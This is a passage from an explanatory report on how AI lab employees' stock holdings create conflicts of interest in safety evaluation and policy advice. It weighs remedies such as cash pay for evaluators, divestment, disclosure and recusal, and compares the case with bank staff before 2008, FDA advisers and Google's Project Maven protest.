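**Paying safety evaluators in cash** instead of equity would remove the most direct conflict. Carlsmith distinguished between replacing safety staff's equity with the same amount of cash and expecting them to give it up without compensation, which would be a large pay cut. He worried that such a cut would drive strong researchers who care about both safety and money to work on making models more powerful instead.

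Equal pay is also hard to define when the stock is rising. If an evaluator receives $400,000 in cash and another researcher receives $400,000 in stock that rises fivefold before it vests, the evaluator ends up $1.6 million behind. A lab could pay the evaluator more cash to make up for the missed gains, but tying the extra cash to the share price would recreate the conflict.

Paying evaluators in cash rather than shares also addresses only their own conflict of interest. It makes their tests more trustworthy, but an evaluator may honestly tell an executive with $4 billion in stock that a model looks dangerous, and the executive may then decide that the evidence isn't strong enough.

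**Divestment** is an option for executives and people who already own shares. An employee could adopt a preset plan to sell her stock as soon as the lockup allows and put the money in a broad fund. She would still own some AI companies through the fund, and her unvested shares would still give her a financial interest in the lab. Pollard reports that Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, and his wife Cari Tuna moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. That removed their private gain but left the same charitable stake as an employee's pledge, unless the non-profit has since sold the shares.

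Donor-advised funds could deal with that stake by selling donated shares as soon as they can. The employee in the example would still have her $8 million for charity, and a later fall in Anthropic's share price wouldn't reduce it. Her causes would also miss any later rise, which is probably why a donor who believes in the company would object. Anthropic could also pay the match in cash. It had $131 billion on hand before the listing, according to Mowshowitz, so matching current pledges in full would have taken about 40% of that. Shareholders might object more to a cash expense than to the cost they already bear from the company's generosity, which Weinberg, in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, describes as a non-cash expense in its accounts.

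Disclosure is the easiest remedy. A researcher who publishes a safety evaluation or advises a legislator could state roughly how much of the lab's stock she owns and how much of it she has pledged. Safety groups could publish the share of their budget that comes from each lab's staff. US election filings list a donor's employer but not her shares, and a grant from a donor-advised fund can be anonymous. Disclosure doesn't make anyone less biased, and it could lead people to dismiss a sound warning because the speaker is rich. But readers of Carlsmith's post could at least weigh his reasons for taking the shares, which they can't do for almost anyone else in such a role.

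**Recusal** means that people with a stake in a decision leave it to others. A government agency can often replace a conflicted drug adviser with an outside expert, but nearly everyone who understands an unreleased model works for the lab and owns its stock. At Anthropic, the people without a financial interest are the trustees who choose most of its directors. The founders and employees may be able to overrule their trust, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

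A lab could avoid this problem by having employees with equity explain the model and its tests, while a small panel of experts paid fixed fees decides whether the model meets the lab's published safety standard. The panel would need its own access to the model, since it would otherwise depend on what those employees chose to tell it. Anthropic has promised outside evaluators access much like an employee's, but it hasn't given them the power to stop a release.

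## How do staff in finance, drug companies and older technology firms compare?

Banks, drug companies and technology firms paid their staff in stock long before frontier labs existed. Their experience offers little evidence that owning shares makes people careful. Lehman Brothers collapsed even though its employees owned nearly a third of the bank. Unlike many lab employees, staff in these industries have seldom campaigned for stricter rules on their own employers.

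| Industry | What staff own | How they act politically | Have they sought stricter rules? | Main limits on conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | Stock they must hold for years, plus cash bonuses | Personal donations, often large | Rarely, and mostly after leaving | Deferred pay, clawbacks, separation of research from sales |
| Drug companies | Stock and options | Mostly through company committees and trade groups | A few whistleblowers; some executives have defended the regulator | An outside regulator whose reviewers can't own drug stock |
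| Older technology firms | Stock they can usually sell once it vests | Mostly Democratic donations, petitions and walkouts | Sometimes, on workplace rights and social media | Insider-trading law and little else |

### Did owning shares make bankers careful?

When Lehman listed in 1994, its employees owned 4% of the bank, worth $60 million. By 2006 they owned about 30%, worth $11 billion, and had to wait up to five years to sell their awards, according to CNNMoney's *Lehman Brothers* (2006). The Tech's *World and Nation* (2008) cited a person close to the bank who said staff received 10% to 60% of their pay in stock. Richard Fuld, the chief executive, wanted employees to "think and act and behave like owners" and said more than 200 of them had at least $10 million in stock, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

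Bear Stearns had a similar level of staff ownership, but most of it probably belonged to senior people. NCEO's *Bear Stearns and Employee Ownership* puts the total at about 30%. Less than 3% was in a general staff share plan, and individual employees held the rest, mainly through award programmes for "key" staff. *The Bear Stearns Blues continue* gives 38.7%, which includes directors.

Staff share ownership was not enough to restrain risk at Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers. According to *Macaskill on markets*, they had the highest staff ownership of the Wall Street banks. Bear Stearns had to sell itself to JPMorgan in March 2008, and Lehman went bankrupt that September. Lehman's shares had fallen from $86.18 in early 2007 to $4.22 a few days before the bankruptcy. An appeals court later ruled that creditors had to be paid before former employees who held Lehman stock units, according to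 Courthouse News, so the units were worthless.

Fuld still defended the idea in 2015, saying he had "27,000 risk managers because they all owned a piece of the firm", Financial Advisor reported. The two failures are good evidence that staff ownership doesn't make a bank safe. They can't show that it made banks more dangerous, especially since Citigroup and others with less of it also needed rescuing.

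One reason may be that bankers cared more about their bonuses than their shares. Suppose a Lehman trader in 2006 owned $1 million of stock in the bank, which was worth about $37 billion. A risky trade earned the bank $20 million that year, and she got 5% of that, or $1 million, as a bonus. If the trade later lost $500 million, her stock would fall by about 1.4%, or less than $14,000, and she would keep the bonus. Olson's theory predicts this, because she would collect the whole bonus but share the loss with every other shareholder.

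Lab employees seem less exposed to this problem because most of their variable pay is stock rather than a cash bonus for one product. But a researcher whose promotion depends on a successful launch faces a similar choice.

Bank employees who raised concerns had little effect. In May 2008 Matthew Lee, a senior vice-president at Lehman, wrote to managers that its accounts might be misleading. Lehman laid him off within weeks, amid wider job cuts. Executives at Neuberger Berman, a Lehman unit that managed clients' money, suggested that Lehman's top people give up their bonuses that year. According to Global Energy Monitor's *Lehman Brothers*, the response was dismissive and included an apology to the executive committee for the suggestion.

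An internal Lehman Brothers document on pay states that the bank paid staff with stock to align their interests with its performance and shareholders' returns, so safety wasn't the main purpose.

### Did bank chiefs profit from the risks they took?

After the crisis, some commentators argued that pay couldn't have encouraged reckless decisions, because top executives had lost fortunes. The chief executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman each lost more than $900 million on paper, measured from the peak share price. In *The Wages of Failure*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) tested this argument by adding up what the top five executives at each bank had already taken out. The amounts are in 2009 dollars.

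| | Bear Stearns' top five | Lehman's top five |
|---|---|---|
| Value of their stakes in early 2000 | $798 million | $601 million |
| Cash bonuses, 2000–2008 | $327 million | $164 million |
| Net proceeds from selling shares, 2000–2008 | $1,106 million | $850 million |
| Value of stock left after the collapse | $29 million | None |
| Overall gain | $664 million | $413 million |

Shareholders who kept their shares throughout lost most of their money, while these executives made large net gains. Neither bank took back any of the bonuses it had paid for record profits that later disappeared.

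Both banks had made executives wait five years before selling stock awards. The wait did little to restrain long-serving executives, because each year another old award became free to sell. Four of Lehman's top five executives sold 23.5 million shares between 2000 and 2007, more than the 18.8 million they still held in 2008. Anthropic's early employees will be in a similar position once the lockup ends, because they will be able to sell a lot of their equity while some of it is still vesting.

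Bebchuk and colleagues noted that the executives kept millions of shares they could have sold in 2007, and so can't have expected a collapse. The executives' pay gave them a reason to accept a higher risk of disaster at an uncertain later date, but the study doesn't show that they acted on it.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, studied a larger group, the chief executives of 95 US banks. They measured how much money each would have gained from a 1% rise in the bank's share price at the end of 2006, and compared this with the bank's share returns from July 2007 to December 2008. Banks whose chiefs had more at stake had lower returns, by 9.6 percentage points for a one-standard-deviation increase in the stake (a typical difference between banks). Larger cash bonuses and more stock options did not predict worse returns after adjusting for other differences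 between the banks.

The chief executives also don't seem to have seen the crisis coming. In most quarters they sold only about 2% of their shares, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no record of any of them hedging against a fall. Their average loss on their shares was $31.5 million, though the median was about $5 million. Fahlenbrach and Stulz concluded that the executives had probably taken risks they wrongly thought were good for shareholders.

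Bhagat and Bolton (2011) compared the two explanations using data from 14 of the largest US financial institutions and mostly sided with Bebchuk and colleagues. They recommended that bank executives' incentive pay consist only of stock and options that the executives couldn't sell or exercise until two to four years after leaving.

The studies differ on whether bad incentives or bad forecasts caused the risk-taking, but neither shows that a large stake made anyone careful. Confident chief executives may have both kept more shares and taken more risks, in which case the shares themselves did no harm. Even so, a lab executive's large shareholding offers little reassurance about a danger the executive doesn't expect.

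Another limitation of the bank evidence is that Fahlenbrach and Stulz counted a chief executive's incentives as good when they matched those of shareholders. A failing bank also hurts its creditors, depositors and taxpayers, so a chief executive could serve shareholders faithfully and still take too much risk for the public. The same would be true at an AI lab whose model could harm people who own none of its stock.

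### Deferred pay and clawbacks

Governments responded by trying to keep bankers' pay at risk for longer. The US bailout programme required the companies it rescued to drop pay that encouraged excessive risk, and G20 leaders promised common standards in September 2009. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators and finance ministries, then set standards under which banks should defer 40% to 60% of a senior employee's variable pay for at least three years and give at least half of that pay in stock or something similar.

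Suppose a banker earns a $1 million bonus under such a rule. The bank pays $500,000 now and $500,000 over the next three years. If her trades go wrong in the second year, the bank can cancel what it still owes her, which is easier than recovering money she has already spent. Under a clawback, she must also return pay she has received.

European countries wrote these ideas into law, and Britain let banks claw back bonuses for at least seven years. In October 2025, British regulators shortened the deferral period for senior managers' bonuses to four years, partly to make London more competitive. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 told regulators to write similar rules for large financial firms. They proposed rules in 2011 and 2016, and some of them did so again in 2024, but none became final.

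The Act also led to a clawback rule for nearly all listed companies, which the SEC adopted in 2022. If a company has to correct its accounts, it must recover any pay that its executives received in the previous three years because of the wrong figures. Anthropic has been subject to this rule since it listed in November 2026. But the rule covers only executives, and only pay that depends on a financial target or the share price, so stock that vests with time is exempt. If a lab misled the public about a safety test but reported its profits correctly, the rule wouldn't require anyone to return pay.

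Companies can choose to go further. After Wells Fargo employees opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for, the bank's board took back about $69 million from its former chief executive, John Stumpf, mostly in stock.

Deferring bonuses hasn't prevented every bank failure. Credit Suisse deferred much of its senior staff's bonuses and still collapsed in 2023. Deferral may have made other bankers more careful, but there is no record of any disasters they avoided as a result.

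A lab that copied these rules would also need to limit how it used them. A bank regulator's clawback rule lists misconduct and serious failures as grounds for taking pay back. If a lab could choose the grounds itself, the same power could discourage people from reporting such failures. OpenAI once threatened to cancel the vested equity of departing staff who wouldn't promise to stay silent.

Finance also has rules for employees whose judgement outsiders rely on. Investment banks employ analysts who advise the public on which shares to buy, while other staff earn fees from the companies that issue those shares. In 2003 ten firms paid about $1.4 billion to settle charges that they had let the fee-earning side influence the analysts. US rules now forbid banks from basing an analyst's pay on particular deals and require analysts to disclose shares they own in the companies they cover. A safety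 evaluator at an AI lab has a similar job, but no comparable rule separates her pay from the launch of the model she is testing.

### What have bank staff asked for in politics?

Bank employees' donations have sometimes moved away from politicians who regulate banks. Goldman Sachs staff gave Barack Obama about $1 million in 2008, more than the employees of any other large company. By October 2012, two years after Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act, they had become the biggest corporate source of donations to his opponent, Mitt Romney, according to The Wall Street Journal.

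This looks more like financial self-interest than anything in the lab employees' donations. But Romney was an obvious choice for bankers because he had run an investment firm, and many of them also resented Obama's criticism of Wall Street. Donors who disliked his tone would have switched too.

There is no well-known case of hundreds of serving bankers asking Congress for stricter rules on banks. The bankers who asked for them had usually left their jobs. For example, Sandy Weill, who built Citigroup into one of the world's largest financial companies, called for breaking up the big banks in 2012, six years after he retired as Citigroup's chairman.

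People who resign publicly have rarely asked for new laws either. Greg Smith left Goldman Sachs in March 2012 and wrote in The New York Times that the bank had stopped putting its clients first. Goldman's shares fell 3.4% that day, cutting its market value by about $2 billion. Smith wanted the bank's directors to change its culture, and Jan Leike later asked much the same of OpenAI.

### Drug companies: staff and outside advisers

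Drug company scientists often own shares or options in their employer, so they gain if regulators approve its medicine. The danger is limited because the company has to convince the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the medicine is safe enough to sell. The FDA bars its reviewers, and other staff who must disclose their finances, from owning shares in the companies it mainly regulates.

A lab's safety evaluators, by contrast, help decide whether to release a model that no outside agency has to approve.

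Drug company staff mostly take part in politics through their employers. They can give to a company political action committee, which typically supports candidates from both parties, and trade groups do much of the lobbying. Some employees have exposed dangerous practices. Cheryl Eckard, a quality manager at GlaxoSmithKline, warned the company about contamination at a factory in Puerto Rico and lost her job in 2003. She wanted the company to follow existing rules, not face new ones. It paid $750 million in 2010 to settle the case, and Eckard received about $96 million of that.

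Drug company executives have also defended the FDA when it suited both their companies and the public. In September 2020, while President Trump was pressing for a quick Covid vaccine, the heads of nine drug companies promised not to seek approval until large trials had shown that their vaccines were safe and effective. In 2023, hundreds of industry executives and investors publicly criticised a judge who had suspended the approval of the abortion pill mifepristone, because they feared that courts could overrule the FDA on any drug.

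"Pacing the Frontier" resembles the vaccine promise because both let competitors avoid a race that could damage them all. The drug companies had an easier task because they already agreed on what a trial should measure, and the FDA could check the results.

The FDA's outside advisers are a better comparison for lab employees who advise governments. The agency often asks a committee of doctors and scientists to vote on a new drug. It doesn't have to follow the vote, but it usually does. Many of these experts have consulted for drug companies, received research money from them or owned their shares.

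Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, studied nearly 16,000 votes by 1,379 committee members between 1997 and 2011. Members with financial ties only to the company behind the drug had about 1.5 times the odds of voting in its favour as members with no ties. If a member without ties had a 50% chance of supporting the drug, a member tied only to its maker would have about a 60% chance. Members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone had five times the odds, which would mean about an 83% chance.

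Members with ties to both the company and its competitors voted much like those with no ties. They may have had less reason to please any one company, or their different interests may have cancelled out. Companies may also choose advisers who already like their products, so the ties might not have caused the difference.

Most lab employees resemble the first group, because nearly all their equity is in one company. An adviser with shares in several labs could be less biased about whether one lab's model is safe, since bad news for that lab may be good for the others. But a slowdown across all labs could lower the value of all her shares, so together they would bias her against it.

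An individual's bias also doesn't always change a group's decision. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined meetings from 2001 to 2004. Excluding members with conflicts would often have made the vote less favourable to the drug, but it wouldn't have changed the majority at any meeting. Several independent members can offset some bias on a committee, but there are none when shareholders alone make a release decision.

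### How drug regulators handle conflicts

US law makes it a crime for government officials, including temporary advisers, to take part in decisions that affect their own financial interests. So an FDA adviser must disclose relevant investments and payments before each meeting. Small holdings may be exempt. If an adviser's interest is too large, she can sell the shares, recuse herself or ask for a waiver.

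The agency can grant a waiver if its need for her expertise outweighs the conflict, but it must publish the waiver before the meeting. Under guidance from 2008, it generally wouldn't consider an adviser with more than $50,000 in conflicting interests. Congress capped the number of waivers in 2007 but removed the cap in 2012, after complaints that committees couldn't find enough experts.

An ordinary Anthropic employee has hundreds of times more than $50,000 at stake. A government that applied the FDA's approach to AI could hear her evidence but wouldn't give her a vote. The European Union's AI Act adopts part of this approach. It set up a scientific panel to help enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and requires the panel's experts to be independent of AI companies.

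The FDA requires companies to report the financial interests of doctors who run their clinical trials. A doctor who owns more than $50,000 of a publicly traded company's stock can still run its trial, but the agency may inspect the data more closely or ask for another study. If the company isn't publicly traded, it has to report any ownership stake, because the stake's value is hard to determine. AI labs could report the same information about the people who test their models.

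Financial disclosures made before a vote don't cover rewards that come later. Charles Piller (2018) examined 107 doctors who had advised the FDA on drugs it then approved, in *Hidden conflicts?*, an investigation for Science. Forty of them later received more than $10,000 from the drugs' makers or competitors, and seven received more than $1 million. Some of this money was research funding rather than personal income, and the payments don't prove that any doctor expected them when voting. An official who regulates AI and hopes to join a lab could have the same kind of conflict, even if she owns no shares.

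### Google's protest against Project Maven

Older technology companies are the closest comparison, since many lab employees used to work for them. In 2018 Google staff learned that the company was helping the Pentagon use AI to analyse drone footage, under a contract called Project Maven. About 4,000 of them signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. They said Google "should not be in the business of war" and asked him to cancel the project and promise never to build military technology. About a dozen employees resigned.

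That June, Google announced it wouldn't renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The contract was worth only millions of dollars at first, although internal emails suggested it might grow to $250 million a year, or about 0.2% of Alphabet's revenue. Employees therefore risked almost none of their own wealth by objecting. The same was true of the Google and OpenAI staff who signed "We Will Not Be Divided" in 2026.

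The Maven letter asked only Google to hold back, whereas "Pacing the Frontier" asked for the means to slow every lab. Experience with Maven supports the second approach. Other contractors, including Palantir, continued the work, and in February 2025 Google removed its promise not to build AI for weapons. A government rule would have bound Google's competitors too, and Google couldn't have dropped it on its own.

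About 4,000 of Google's roughly 85,000 employees signed the Maven letter, while the later letter, "Pacing the Frontier", had 191 signatories from Google on its first day. But its organisers seem to have approached mainly senior AI researchers, so the difference doesn't show how many employees agreed with each letter.

Technology employees have occasionally asked for laws. After 20,000 Google workers walked out over sexual harassment in November 2018, some of the activists went to Washington to support a ban on contract clauses that force employees into private arbitration. In 2022 Congress banned these clauses for sexual harassment and assault cases. Frances Haugen, who had left Facebook with thousands of internal documents, asked Congress in 2021 to create a regulator for social media. Facebook was already running advertisements in favour of new internet rules, much as the AI labs now say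 they welcome regulation.

Some Amazon employees used their shares to press the company. In 2018 they proposed a shareholder vote on a climate plan, and more than 8,000 colleagues later supported it in an open letter. Shareholders rejected the proposal in May 2019, but Amazon announced a climate plan that September, the day before a staff walkout. Lab employees would find this harder to copy because Google pays its staff in stock without votes and Anthropic's ordinary shares carry little power.

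### Do technology founders oppose regulation?

Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2019), in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, surveyed more than 600 founders and leaders of technology companies. Most supported higher taxes on the rich, social programmes and liberal positions on social questions. But they were much more hostile to regulation than other Democrats, especially to rules on how companies treat workers.

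The founders may oppose regulation partly because it would cost them money, but they support taxes on the rich, which would also cost them money. The political scientists also surveyed Stanford students, who did not yet have companies to protect, and found a similar difference between those studying computer science and those studying biology. The researchers concluded that the founders' general beliefs about markets and government explain part of their opposition.

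This supports the view that people often choose an industry that fits their politics, as many Anthropic employees seem to have done. However, the survey predates the current debate over frontier models and provides little evidence about ordinary employees. A founder who opposes labour rules might still want the government to test dangerous AI.

### Do lab staff donate more than earlier technology workers?

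Employees of large technology companies mostly donate to Democrats. Pardes and Burke, in *Big Tech Moves (Slightly) to the Right*, found that Republicans received 15% of donations from staff at Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta in one midterm cycle, a larger share than in the previous two cycles. Lab employees' support for Democrats such as Alex Bores and Scott Wiener fits this pattern, although it is more unusual to choose candidates because they wrote AI safety laws.

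Google employees have given much less to the same two candidates. Transformer's *$274,451 in individual donations to AI-related political spending organizations* lists $80,151 from them to Wiener and $73,800 to Bores. They also gave $18,500 to Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator. By the end of June, Anthropic staff had given Bores alone $254,000, although Alphabet has more than 30 times as many employees as Anthropic.

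Most Alphabet employees don't work on frontier AI, so Google DeepMind is a fairer comparison. Mission Local found at least $320,000 in federal donations from DeepMind staff. If the lab has about 10,000 employees, that is about $32 each, compared with roughly $750 at Anthropic. Both averages depend heavily on a few large donors. The gap fits the idea that people with more money at stake in AI rules give more, but Anthropic's staff also have more money to give and were probably more interested in AI safety when they joined.

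The San Francisco Standard compared lab employees' donations in 2026 with those at earlier technology firms after those firms had gone public. The comparison is useful but uneven, because staff at the earlier firms could already sell their stock on an exchange. *Anthropic to give $50M to charity, as it seeks $1.3 trillion valuation* (Sos, 2026) reported that Anthropic was still preparing for its listing on 11 November, a week after the midterm elections. Its employees had been able to sell some shares in a tender offer, but most of their wealth was still on paper.

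If lab employees gave less than those earlier workers, it may be because they lacked cash, and if they gave more, the difference could grow once they can sell their shares freely. The 2028 election will allow a fairer comparison, though researchers would still need to adjust for inflation, the number of employees and the size of their holdings, and to account for super PACs, which didn't exist when Google listed in 2004.

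Bowers (2026) wrote in June, in *Anthropic and OpenAI are going public*, that nearly 1,300 people in San Francisco were about to become multimillionaires, and that this had happened there before. Employees of earlier technology companies also had private political views, but few of the largest donors among them made regulation of their own product their main cause.

Technology workers face few special rules about conflicts of interest. Insider-trading law limits when they can sell their shares, but they can usually advise legislators without disclosing them. If they take government jobs, they fall under the same criminal conflict-of-interest law as FDA advisers. David Sacks, President Trump's technology adviser, sold some investments in 2025 and received waivers for others, which the government had to explain in writing. A lab employee who advises the same officials from outside government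 doesn't need a waiver.

### What is unusual about AI lab staff?

Anthropic's staff aren't unusual in owning a large part of their company. Lehman's employees owned about 30% of their bank, twice the share that Anthropic's staff own. But the Lehman employees' stake was worth $11 billion, which would have averaged about $400,000 for each of 27,000 people, not adjusted for inflation. Anthropic's employees, excluding the founders, have perhaps $17.5 million each on average. That could make them more dependent on the share price, but it also lets more of them leave or pay for a political campaign.

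AI is unusual in how many current employees have publicly warned that their product could cause a catastrophe, and in how many of the largest donors support politicians who want to regulate it. Bankers before 2008 had no comparable campaign, and drug company staff have rarely questioned whether their industry should slow down. Protests against military work and companies that say they welcome regulation both predate AI labs.

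This doesn't necessarily mean lab employees are less selfish. Bankers who opposed new rules had already seen drafts that would cut their profits, whereas most AI safety laws so far have cost the labs little. If Congress proposed a rule as expensive as the ones banks faced after 2008, lab employees' donations might start to resemble those of Goldman's employees in 2012.

The finance studies also can't show how ordinary lab employees would respond to their equity, because the best ones cover chief executives and other top managers. They are more relevant to lab leaders such as Dario Amodei or Greg Brockman, but even then the comparison is imperfect, because bank losses and fraud eventually show up in a company's accounts and a dangerous flaw in a model may not.

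The comparison with drug companies fails for a different reason. An FDA committee votes on a particular medicine for a particular disease, using trials designed to measure its benefits and side effects, but governments have no equally reliable test for whether a general AI model is safe. Even if they copied the FDA's rules on waivers and shareholdings, the independent experts would still have to rely on tests that the labs' shareholders mostly designed.
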